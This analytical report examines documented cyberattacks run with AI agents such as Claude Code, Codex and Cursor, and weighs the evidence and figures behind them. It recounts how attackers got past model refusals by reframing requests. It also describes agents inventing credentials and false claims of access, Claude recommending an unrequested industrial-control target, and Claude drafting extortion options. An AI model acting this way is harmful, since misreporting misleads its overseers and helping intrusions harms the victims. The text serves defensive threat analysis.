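Anthropic estimates that AI independently carried out 80 to 90% of the group's tactical work, the hands-on part of an attack, such as scanning, writing exploits and sorting data. The company inferred this share from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but its report does not include the underlying counts.

The company has also described the figure in different ways. It is a share of tactical work in the full report, of the whole campaign in the shorter summary, of tasks in Graham's written testimony, and of the work that people previously had to do in his spoken testimony. These shares can differ widely. In the two timed examples, for instance, people account for only about 3 to 5% of the hours, which is even less than the figure implies.

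If people do 10 to 20% of the work, the whole job is five to ten times what they do themselves, so each person gets through the work of five to ten people. Graham's preliminary estimate, a ten-person team managed by one operator, is at the top of that range.

The percentage leaves out the building of the scaffold, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and took intensive human work. How much this omission matters depends on the number of targets. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scaffold took 300 hours to build and each target then needed 10 hours of human work and 90 hours of agent work. With one target, people would do 310 of the 400 hours, or 78%. With 30 targets, they would do 600 of 3,300 hours, or 18%. The effort of building such a scaffold is therefore much easier to justify for 30 attacks than for one.

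Anything the group did without Claude is missing too, because Anthropic can see only how its own models are used. The figure also does not show how much of the work needed AI. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, objected that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

Speed was one of Anthropic's main arguments that the attack was highly autonomous. Its summary first gave the peak as thousands of requests per second, but a day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. No person can type that fast, but ordinary scanning software can send requests even faster, so speed alone is weak evidence that a model was making the decisions. The variety of the work is better evidence, since a scanner does not write an exploit for the flaw it has found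 or sort stolen files by their intelligence value.

### Findings that the agents made up

Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Klein said it sometimes claimed to have entered an internal system when it had not.

These agents' reports did not always match the feedback they had received, though an agent should notice when, for example, a login fails. The group therefore had to check every claimed success, which took up time the agents had saved. A state-backed group presumably had people skilled enough to do this.

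Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that these errors remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some attackers have since handed part of the checking to software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose system retested the agents' findings before adding them to a report.

### The dispute over the evidence

Public reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the address of an attacker's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 contained none, so defenders could not check whether the same group had attacked them. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint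 and added that the attackers used only off-the-shelf techniques, which existing security products can detect. A security consultant quoted by The Stack summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs but did not want to release them publicly.

Other critics doubted that the agents could have done so much. Some even called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. Tentler misreads the estimate, which is the agents' share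 of the work, not their success rate. Anthropic reported frequent hallucinations and few successful intrusions. His doubts are also harder to sustain because researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a similar system that used a public version of ChatGPT.

Ars Technica raised the stronger objection that the group might have done at least as well with older methods, given how few attacks succeeded. Nobody can rule this out, because there is no similar campaign without AI to compare it with. But three or four break-ins out of 30 may be enough for a spy, especially if each attempt takes little labour.

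The attribution to China is also hard to check. Graham testified that the group's hidden network infrastructure pointed to China, that its targets matched known Chinese interests, and that its operators kept Chinese working hours, breaking for lunch and taking national holidays off. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence. China's foreign ministry replied that the company was making accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

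Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice them. She suggested they might have wanted the publicity, as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that American models were the best available. Anthropic had an interest in this explanation, because it favours keeping advanced chips from China and Graham used the case to argue for that policy. His explanation is still more plausible than Saade's, since a group that wanted to be noticed had little reason to hide its activity so carefully.

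MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, has since added an entry for the campaign, listing 26 techniques. The entry helps defenders compare the campaign with other attacks. But all 26 techniques are based on a single source, and their descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report, so MITRE has classified the case without independently confirming it.

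Other attacks have left records that do not come from Anthropic. *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), by the security company Check Point Research, contrasts GTG-1002 with a later breach of Mexican government bodies, for which investigators recovered material from the attacker's own servers. It also describes Bissa Scanner, a criminal operation with more than 900 confirmed break-ins, which researchers discovered through a server its operator had left exposed. Claude Code had a smaller part in that operation, helping the operator maintain the attack software and pick out the most valuable victims, while conventional programs did the breaking in.

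These records make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 easier to believe, because they show other attackers using the same coding agent in real operations over the following months. They can't confirm the 80 to 90% figure or the link to China, which both still depend on Anthropic's word. Anthropic has published indicators for several of its 2026 cases, and Microsoft published its own report on the methods used in one of them, an espionage operation that reached its victims through hotel wifi.

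Check Point Research adds that every operation in its digest was discovered through an attacker's carelessness or an AI provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. Careful attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines may therefore be missing from the public record.

### What the team had that the extortionist lacked

The extortionist may have reached more organisations in a month than the state-backed group, GTG-1002, did in its whole campaign. Comparing these totals is misleading because the extortionist scanned thousands of gateways and attacked the weak ones, whereas GTG-1002 picked its targets first and then had to find a way in. Its targets included large technology companies and government agencies, which tend to be better defended than a small charity or clinic.

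The group's scaffold let its agents work on many targets in parallel and pause for approval at set points, while the extortionist directed the agent much more closely. The group could also afford a network to disguise its traffic. After the first intrusions, it appears to have handed its access to other teams, who could go on spying for months. The extortionist had nobody to hand access to and could earn money only by contacting the victims, which revealed the break-in to them.

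Most of these advantages come from money and staff, but a scaffold is software that others can copy. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that GTG-1002's way of working "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". Public software reproduces much of the scaffold, so a lone attacker can skip building it, which Klein had called the hardest part.

The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its examples come from spies, criminals and activists:

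- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected its malicious software, agents rebuilt the software automatically, whereas the extortionist of 2025 had asked Claude Code for each new version.
- One criminal suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all the work.
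- A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys and took about 140,000 records from one platform, including people's political opinions.

People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took, much as in GTG-1002. Anthropic selected these cases as the most notable it had found, and it can investigate only people who use its models. Its statement shows that many kinds of attacker have used the method, but not how common it is among them.

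The company also concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The evidence is better than it was in 2025, when the company's main example was a well-resourced state group, but the newer attackers were not all novices. One Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations and used agents to search for zero-days around the clock. Two of its members were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one of them had interned at a security company.

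## The breach of Mexican government bodies by one operator

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into Mexico's federal tax authority and several other public bodies. Much more is known about this campaign than about GTG-1002's because the attacker left records of it open on the internet. They included long conversations with Claude. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the records while testing new ways to observe hackers online, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit published a first account in February 2026 and a technical report in April.

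### Seven weeks inside government networks

SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of the technical report, dates the preparations to November 2025. The operator had written prompts before attacking any live system.

The tax authority, SAT, was an early target. When the operator told Claude to delete logs, Claude objected that legitimate testers don't need to hide their actions. The operator then changed approach, and about 40 minutes after the first refusal Claude was running commands on a government server. It continued to refuse some requests during the campaign. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that it sometimes asked for proof of authorisation or declined to write a particular tool.

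Inside the networks, the operator collected credentials, expanded their access and copied out data. The operator may have chosen some victims while the attack was under way. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the operator wanted as many government identities as possible and asked Claude where else to find them. By the end, the operator had built a service inside SAT's systems that looked up taxpayers in real time, and another system that forged tax certificates using genuine data. Thomson Reuters reported that the operator also targeted the private keys behind Mexico's official electronic signatures.

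SOCRadar lists nine bodies:

| Public body | What the attacker took or reached |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority (SAT) | 195 million taxpayer records and 52 million directory entries |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records and thousands of employee credentials |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property-owner records |
| Jalisco | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims and 37 database servers |
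| National Electoral Institute (INE) | 13,800 voter-card records |
| Michoacán | 2.28 million property records and 2,000 accounts with readable passwords |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 purchasing records and 5,000 supplier bids |
| Tamaulipas | The system that manages user accounts |
| Mexico City health department | An email server |

### Five commands per prompt

The recovered record covers 34 sessions with Claude Code, in which the operator wrote 1,088 prompts and Claude ran 5,317 commands, or about 4.9 commands per prompt. An average session had 32 prompts and 156 commands.

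For each instruction in ordinary language, Claude wrote and ran about five commands, which the operator didn't have to type or even know how to write. The 1,088 prompts over seven weeks come to about 22 a day, few enough for one person to write and still have time to read the results. Still, this operator gave directions far more often than GTG-1002's, who made only a handful of critical decisions in each campaign.

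SOCRadar attributes about 75% of the commands run remotely on victims' machines to Claude Code. If the 5,317 commands are that 75%, there were about 7,090 in total, of which roughly 1,770 came from elsewhere. If the operator typed all of those by hand, adding the 1,088 prompts gives about 2,860 entries for 7,090 commands. That is about 2.5 commands per entry, about half the first ratio.

Neither figure measures how much work the agent saved. One command may list the files in a folder, while another starts a script that performs hundreds of operations, and Gambit recovered more than 400 attack scripts. The count also rises when the agent makes mistakes. In one log, Claude edited its script eight times in seven minutes, where an expert might have needed one or two attempts. The ratio also leaves out the preparation in November and the hours the operator spent reading output. Comparing the hours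 worked with and without the agent would be a much better measure.

The operator also learned from Claude. In the transcripts, the operator asks Claude to explain unfamiliar systems, and the explanations let the work continue. But the operator was probably not a beginner. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), citing Gambit, reports that several of the victims were hacked manually.

### Why the reading mattered

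The operator used Claude Code for most of the breaking in and the work on victims' machines, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze the data taken from them. A custom program collected technical data, including settings and credentials, from 305 servers inside SAT and sent it to GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API. This produced 2,597 structured reports, eight or nine per server.

According to Simpson, the reports identified the internal machines to attack next and the credentials to use. Check Point Research describes how the operator then used these reports to set tasks for new Claude sessions, so each round of reading helped with the next intrusion.

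An intruder who has just entered a large network has little idea what most of its hundreds of machines do. Finding the valuable ones requires skill, and the longer it takes, the more chance the victim has to notice. If a specialist needed half an hour for each server, 305 servers would take about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, whereas a model can examine many of them at once.

A stolen tax database is worth little to a criminal who can't find the right entries in it. The lookup service and the certificate forger both made the stolen records usable. The extortionist of 2025 had benefited similarly when Claude Code read victims' financial accounts to suggest a ransom.

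OpenAI's public statements about its part are hard to reconcile. In February 2026 it said that its tools had refused the operator's attempts to break its rules. In May it told Infosecurity Magazine, in *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, that GPT-4.1 had analysed and summarised content from the breached systems, which it called "inherently dual use". Both statements could be true if the models refused explicit requests for help with an attack but accepted requests for a summary. But according to Gambit, ChatGPT also advised on how to move through a network and how likely the operation was to be detected, which sounds like help with an attack.

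OpenAI's point about dual use is reasonable, because a security team investigating a break-in on its own servers would send a model much the same data and ask much the same questions. A provider therefore has less evidence of misuse when a model reads stolen material than when it runs commands on someone else's server.

### The water utility in Monterrey

In January 2026 the operator got into the office network of the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine this part of the campaign. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, mostly attack scripts written by AI. One was a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote and kept extending as parts of it failed. Dragos found only well-known techniques in it. The operator gained speed, doing in hours work that would normally take days or weeks.

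A utility's office computers are usually called its IT, and the systems that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves, are called its operational technology (OT). The operator asked Claude to survey the office network but, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, did not ask it to look for industrial systems. Within hours of the operator gaining access to the office network, Claude had nevertheless identified a server whose software passes data between IT and OT, rated it a high-value target because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended targeting it.

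Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them in two automated rounds. None worked. The operator went back to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the utility's control systems.

Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new industrial capability but make operational technology (OT) more visible to intruders who are already inside an office network. This matters because, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, far more attackers know office networks than know industrial ones. An agent that points out the industrial system can direct attackers to a target they would otherwise have passed by.

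The Monterrey case supports this argument, though it is only one example. The agent recognised a commercial product with public documentation, and a person could have learned the same thing by looking up the product's name. But the operator had shown no interest in industrial systems and might never have looked. An agent that examines every server on a network can find such systems even when its operator isn't looking for them.

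The case is much weaker evidence on whether an agent can disrupt a water supply. Even with a working password, an attacker who wants to cause damage has to understand how the plant runs and how its safety systems will respond. Claude never got past the login, so its failure doesn't show whether it could have helped with that. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised industrial knowledge, but an unsuccessful login attempt can't establish that. WaterISAC, the US water sector's body for sharing security information, stays closer to the evidence in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. It describes attacks with AI as not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but says AI makes common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit.

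Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, advises utilities not to rely on prevention alone, although prevention was enough in Monterrey. Its finding that the models brought no new industrial capability is more persuasive than this advice, because a company that sells industrial security has little commercial reason to play down the danger.

By August 2026 there was evidence of attacks that had gone further. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of industrial device that had played a key role in a series of attacks on American water systems. The attackers affected water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water, but disruption was limited. The suspects were Iranian hackers, who have studied such devices for years, so these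 attacks are weak evidence of what someone without industrial knowledge could do. Experts told Axios that AI had mainly reduced the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses.

### How many attackers, and how many victims

SOCRadar and Check Point Research attribute the Mexican campaign to a single operator. Live Science describes a small group, and OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems* (2026) describes a "small, unknown band of hackers". Even Gambit's Simpson has referred to "the human operator" on one occasion and "the attackers" on another.

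A single operator is a reasonable reading of the evidence but not an established fact, because the transcripts record what was typed and not how many people typed it. The pace of about 22 prompts a day fits one person, but it would also fit three people if one prompted Claude while the others hacked by hand or sorted data. In that case, the output per person would be a third of what the single-operator accounts imply.

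The motive is uncertain too. Check Point Research calls it financial, while a summary on daily.dev describes the attackers as hacktivists, meaning people who hack for a political cause. Gambit thought the aim might be to create false identities, but in February it did not know whether anyone had used the stolen identities. Gambit saw no sign that a foreign government was involved.

In June 2026 the security company CloudSEK described a similar campaign against Mexican public bodies and attributed it, with medium confidence, to a hacking group called Mexican Mafia. CloudSEK noted overlaps with Gambit's case but did not attribute that case to the group. AI had helped the attackers in the later campaign get past technical problems but had not made them more careful. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that they too had left their AI tools exposed online.

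Accounts differ on the number of victims. TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* gives an early count of at least ten government bodies plus a financial institution. *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, includes the financial institution among the ten. SOCRadar's summary of the April report lists nine, including the water utility, while Dragos lists 11 government organisations plus the utility. Some of the difference may come from what counts as a breach. For the Mexico City health department, for example, SOCRadar lists only an exploited email server.

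### Records are not people

The most widely repeated figure, 195 million taxpayer records, is larger than Mexico's population of about 130 million. A tax register also contains companies and may keep entries for people who have died. Some reports called the records 195 million "identities", which suggests that each one belongs to a different person. The 220 million civil records also outnumber the population, because one person can have records for birth, marriage and death.

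Gambit first reported the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, which allows a rough check of what was taken. If all of it had been taxpayer records, each would have averaged about 770 bytes, enough for a name, an address and a few numbers. That fits a register of basic details much better than full tax files, though such details are still enough for a good deal of fraud.

The size of the breach also depends on whether one counts data the attacker took or data the attacker could have taken. At the electoral institute, Gambit found that the attacker had copied 13,800 voter-card records and estimated that tens of millions were accessible. The server count also varies. SOCRadar reports 305 at SAT, while Cybersecurity Dive cites Gambit for thousands across the campaign.

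### What the agencies and companies said

Several of the supposed victims denied being breached. SAT reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, according to ThePrint. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government said that only federal networks were affected, which is hard to reconcile with Gambit's list of patient records and database servers from the state. Mexican officials said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but it is unclear whether they meant this campaign.

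A clean log is weak evidence that no breach occurred, because the transcripts show the operator telling Claude to delete logs. Past denials have not always been reliable either. CloudSEK recounts that in 2024 the government of Oaxaca denied a theft of police data claimed by the group Mexican Mafia, which then put its own image on the state's official website.

Gambit had reason to want attention, as it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its first account. But other companies have confirmed parts of the story. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, and said that the operator had kept probing Claude until its safeguards failed. OpenAI confirmed the use of GPT-4.1, and Dragos examined the Monterrey files itself. This evidence makes it very likely that the campaign took place and that AI did much of the work. None of the three companies confirmed the totals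 of stolen records, which come from Gambit's analysis.

### How much weak security explains

Gambit found tailored exploits for 20 vulnerabilities, all of them already known, so the operator needed no zero-days. Some of the victims ran software that its makers no longer supported, and Michoacán stored passwords in readable form. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* notes that the flaws were spread across several levels of government.

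The same operator used the same AI products to attack Monterrey's water utility. The operator tried several ways of moving further into the utility's network, but most failed, which SOCRadar attributes to up-to-date software, better maintenance and more careful handling of credentials. The operator took several thousand purchasing records and bids, compared with hundreds of millions of records from SAT and the civil registry. A water utility holds less personal data than a tax authority, and the operator may have put less effort into this attack. Even so, ordinary upkeep seems to have greatly limited what an attacker with an agent could do.

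Weak security would have let in attackers without AI, as it had before. Recorded Future's *Evaluating Mexico’s New Cybersecurity Plan* describes repeated incidents at federal, state and local institutions. The hacking group Mexican Mafia broke into Mexico City's judiciary in August 2024, before coding agents were on general sale. One member said it took 10 to 15 minutes because the systems were old and unpatched.

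The agents probably helped most by making the operator faster. CloudSEK lists 11 attacks that Mexican Mafia, a group with several members, carried out or claimed between early 2024 and October 2024. The operator of 2025–26, possibly working alone, breached nine government bodies in about seven weeks. The comparison is rough because some of the group's 11 claims were only offers to sell access or reports of flaws, but excluding them would widen the gap.

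## An attacker with little skill and fourteen breached companies

The operator in Mexico probably knew how to hack before using an agent. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) gives better evidence on whether an agent can make up for missing skill. A friend of the OALABS researchers discovered that someone had broken into their server and was using it to attack other organisations. The friend copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine.

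The attacker had installed Claude Code and Codex on that server, and both agents save their session records on the machine where they run. The folder therefore held records of more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning. The researchers had Claude write a program to sort the records because there were so many.

The copy of Claude Code was stolen from a software developer who had used it for website design and other harmless projects. An intruder broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the installation was on a machine the attacker controlled. The folder also contained other people's copies of Claude in compressed archives, so the attacker seems to have made a habit of this. According to HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*,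 the copies included login tokens, so their owners may have been paying for the attacker's use of the model.

### What the agents supplied

The attacker mostly gave Claude vague goals, in messages full of typing and grammar mistakes. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* lists the human contribution as targets, goals, credentials and prompts. Claude worked out the steps. It checked which of a target's services were exposed to the internet, looked up known vulnerabilities in them, wrote and tested exploits, and searched the target's systems for valuable data. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the agent supplied "much of the structure and technical execution".

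Claude supplied a good deal of technical knowledge and did nearly all of the programming. The attacker also needed less persistence, because Claude kept trying after errors that might have stopped a beginner. The attacker sometimes told Claude to work through several targets without stopping for approval. There were more than 1,000 sessions, or over 70 for each of the 14 breaches, although the total includes failed attempts and work unrelated to hacking.

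Codex had a smaller part. The attacker used it to research how criminals sell access to company networks and to check for suspicious activity on the attacker's own machines. It refused several requests that involved live targets.

The attacker misrepresented the purpose of the work, and the models' safeguards rarely blocked the requests. OALABS counted nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex. Most came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* mentions only one request that the attacker never got past the safeguards, an attempt to steal data from the accounts of a particular person and their family. The researchers also ran into several blocks while building the program to study the logs. Security testers make many of the same requests, so the model had little evidence of the work's purpose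 besides the attacker's word.

### Fourteen breaches and no known income

The logs record breaches of at least 14 companies. Published accounts describe the victims mainly by the data stolen from them: customer and business databases, invoices, financial records, personal information, passwords and keys to cloud services. Claude copied entire databases to the attacker's server to go through them there. HEAL Security also reports that the attacker controlled some government servers.

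The most valuable target was a computer that handled bitcoin payments and held close to 70 bitcoin, worth about $4 million. The attacker copied its wallet file but failed to steal the money, because the file was encrypted and the agent's patience and programming ability could not make up for the missing password.

For each victim, Claude wrote a report on how it had broken in and what the stolen data might be worth. It also ranked the companies by expected income in a document titled "Goldmine", and suggested making money through extortion, selling the data or the access, email fraud and direct theft. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used vague, low-skill prompts in Claude and Codex* reports that OALABS found no evidence that the attacker sold any of the data or extorted any of the companies. The attacker may still have earned money, because a sale arranged elsewhere would not appear in these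 logs.

A list of suggestions might not be enough, because an extortionist still has to convince a victim that the threat is real, bargain for days, and collect the money without the police tracing them. A seller of stolen goods has to find a buyer who will trust a stranger. These tasks don't give an agent the quick feedback that helps it correct its exploits. Claude had no feedback on its valuations because nobody had made an offer.

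Another extortion operation from 2026 failed at the same point. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes JADEPUFFER, which the security company Sysdig believes a language model ran from end to end. The break-in and the encryption worked. But the program didn't keep the keys, so no victim could have recovered files by paying, and the ransom note gave the example address from Bitcoin's documentation, so the payment would not have reached the criminal.

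The attacker in the OALABS case was also bad at keeping secrets. They ran the agents on someone else's server, so its owner could copy everything. They asked Claude to edit a résumé containing a full name and education history, and later confirmed a home internet address to the agent while looking into a possible break-in. Based on these and other clues, OALABS believes it knows who the attacker is.

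OALABS thinks an attacker could do the same work with Kimi, a less restrictive Chinese model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) suggests that a model running on the attacker's own computer could also do it. Both are expert judgements rather than test results. Even with one of these models, an agent that keeps session records in its working folder would have left the same résumé on the same server.

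### The extortionists who used Cursor

Aurora, also written Aur0ra, is a Russian-speaking ransomware group that has been active since about April 2026. Its members used the agent in Cursor, a code editor. They too gave themselves away by leaving a server unsecured, according to Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026). Gambit Security, which had found the Mexican records, also found this server.

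The server held 28 chat sessions from April and May. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* reports that Gambit counted ten target organisations, while Reuters put confirmed breaches at seven or more. Most of the victims were ordinary businesses. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) lists, among others, a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German maker of garage doors, an Argentine distributor of medicines and a Scottish agency that certifies helicopter landing decks.

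The agent scanned internal networks, checked what each stolen account could do, set up remote connections and tried exploits. Many of its commands failed at first, and the hackers refined their instructions until some of the commands worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* notes that the agent did not always achieve its objectives.

Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Reuters that the AI probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster". This is an informed guess, since nobody timed the same people working without the agent. If this refers to their rate of work, a crew that would have attacked ten organisations could attack 13 to 15 in the same time. The gain applies only to tasks the agent helps with, and negotiating with a victim may take as long as before.

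Cursor was one part of a larger business. UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory* (2026) summarises an investigation by CloudSEK, which found that attackers had targeted more than 20 organisations in nine countries between April and July. They took control of the central account system at 17 of them, and four later appeared on Aurora's extortion website. UltraViolet Cyber also reports that researchers traced ransom payments through a laundering network that pooled money from several victims.

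| | Attacker in the OALABS case | Aurora extortionists |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Claude Code, with some use of Codex | Cursor, running a Claude model |
| Recovered sessions | More than 1,000 | 28 |
| Known breaches in those records | At least 14 companies | At least 7 companies |
| Main gain from the agent | Technical work the attacker apparently could not do | Less time spent on manual steps |
| Income | None known | Ransom payments traced |
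| How the records came out | Agents left on another person's server | Server left unsecured |

The choice of model doesn't explain the difference in income. The OALABS attacker had Claude Opus 4.5, while Aurora used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model of the same generation. Aurora had its own ransomware, a website for threatening victims and a way to launder the proceeds.

### More attackers, or more attacks by each

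An agent can increase the number of people able to attack by lowering the skill they need to start. It can also help already skilled attackers carry out more attacks each. Even if these two effects add the same number of breaches, they can do different amounts of harm.

Suppose 100 skilled criminals each break into ten organisations a year, 1,000 in all. If agents make them 40% faster and they spend all the time saved on more attacks, they add 400 breaches. Twenty-nine newcomers who each breach 14 companies add about as many. But if the skilled criminals collect a ransom from one victim in five, their extra breaches bring in 80 more payments, while newcomers who can't collect ransoms add none. A patient whose records are stolen may not care which group did it, but the skilled group matters far more to a company deciding how much to set aside for ransoms.

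The case for worrying most about newcomers is partly that many more people lack hacking skills than have them, and partly that there are signs the skilled no longer stand out. Virtual Uncle's *The Gap Between Elite Hackers and Amateurs Just Collapsed* reports on Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, in which the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. "Collapsed" overstates this finding, because the number of techniques a person tried is little evidence of how well they worked or whether the person avoided getting caught.

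The evidence on the other side comes from groups that were already making a living from cybercrime. Uren points to FulcrumSec, an extortion group that claims 25 victims. It breaks in by simple means that don't require AI, but it uses agents to study the stolen data and justify its price. It demanded $25 million from the drug company Novo Nordisk after taking what it said was 1.3 terabytes of data. Uren also cites a large AI-driven campaign linked to the ransomware groups INC and Lynx, which he thinks are breaking in more often because a smaller share of victims now pay.

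Bissa Scanner, the operation with over 900 confirmed break-ins, is another example of raised output. According to The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026), its operator scanned millions of targets and then concentrated on selected victims. Fewer than one in a thousand targets yielded a break-in, so much of the profit depends on sorting the results.

For now, experienced groups seem to gain more from agents when the aim is money. Newcomers may already be as great a threat when the theft itself does the harm, as with medical or police records. The gap would also narrow if newcomers stopped trying to collect ransoms and sold their access to gangs that know how to collect them. Middlemen called access brokers have traded in such access for years. The OALABS attacker used Codex to study this market, though there is no sign of a sale.

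### Judging skill from a log

Both cases depend on researchers' reading of recovered logs, which are weak evidence of how much an attacker knows. A vague instruction may come from someone who doesn't know the next step, or from an expert who has learned that the agent will find it. BGR reports that another AI may have written some of the OALABS attacker's prompts, in which case even a well-informed instruction would be weak evidence of the person's own knowledge. This attacker also wasn't a complete beginner, having hijacked several other people's agents and reused them.

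The attacker's carelessness seems like stronger evidence of inexperience, especially the résumé, which is hard to explain any other way. The exposed records are weaker evidence, because beginners aren't the only ones who leave records exposed. Aurora did it while running a profitable extortion business, and the operator in Mexico did it too.

Aurora's skill is also uncertain. eSecurity Planet concludes that the near-term threat is experienced criminals using agents to skip slow manual steps. OODA Loop, describing the same chats, compares the operator to "a junior intruder working a shift with a senior engineer on call", which is close to how OALABS describes its novice. Both readings may be right if the group was experienced and the operator was not. An agent may let a gang's junior members do work that a senior member used to do.

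Anthropic similarly wrote in September 2026 that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Investigators used to infer an attacker's training from the quality of the tools, but when a model writes the tools, their quality reflects the model's abilities.

The sample is also skewed. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* studied many such logs, which were obtained through attackers' mistakes. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos found hackers of all skill levels using AI. But careful attackers, whose logs are missing, are probably more skilled on average, so the recovered logs are likely to make the typical user of an agent look less capable than they are.

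What the same person would have managed without the agent cannot be determined from logs. Some of the 14 companies had left known flaws exposed to the internet, and a patient beginner with published tools might have broken into a few of them. Measuring how much the agent contributed would require a comparison group, as in the randomised trials researchers have run with novices in biology.

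## More than 100 websites breached for about $5,000

In autumn 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites. The agents broke into more than 100 of them, using about $5,000 worth of AI. It is hard to tell how much the OALABS attacker or Aurora spent on AI.

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched the agents operate on Cairn, a free platform where several agents work on a problem together. He had been searching the web for copies of Cairn that users had left open by mistake, and starting around 2 October he found about two dozen that hackers were using for malicious purposes. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) made the findings public. Fagerland's report did not name the victims, so Reuters identified them from the hacker's Cairn activity.

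The hacker began on 25 September with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions outlined the hacker's preferred ways of breaking in using fewer than 100 Chinese characters, about the length of a short paragraph in English. By comparison, the operator in Mexico wrote 1,088 prompts to breach nine public bodies, about 120 for each. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, reports that a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The agents appeared to run on a mixture of Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

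Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of the agents' work. When they found no weakness in one large company's main web application, they searched for related systems, found one reachable from the internet, and reported getting in through it after hours of trial and error. He said this was beyond the ability of a "script kiddie", a beginner who runs other people's tools.

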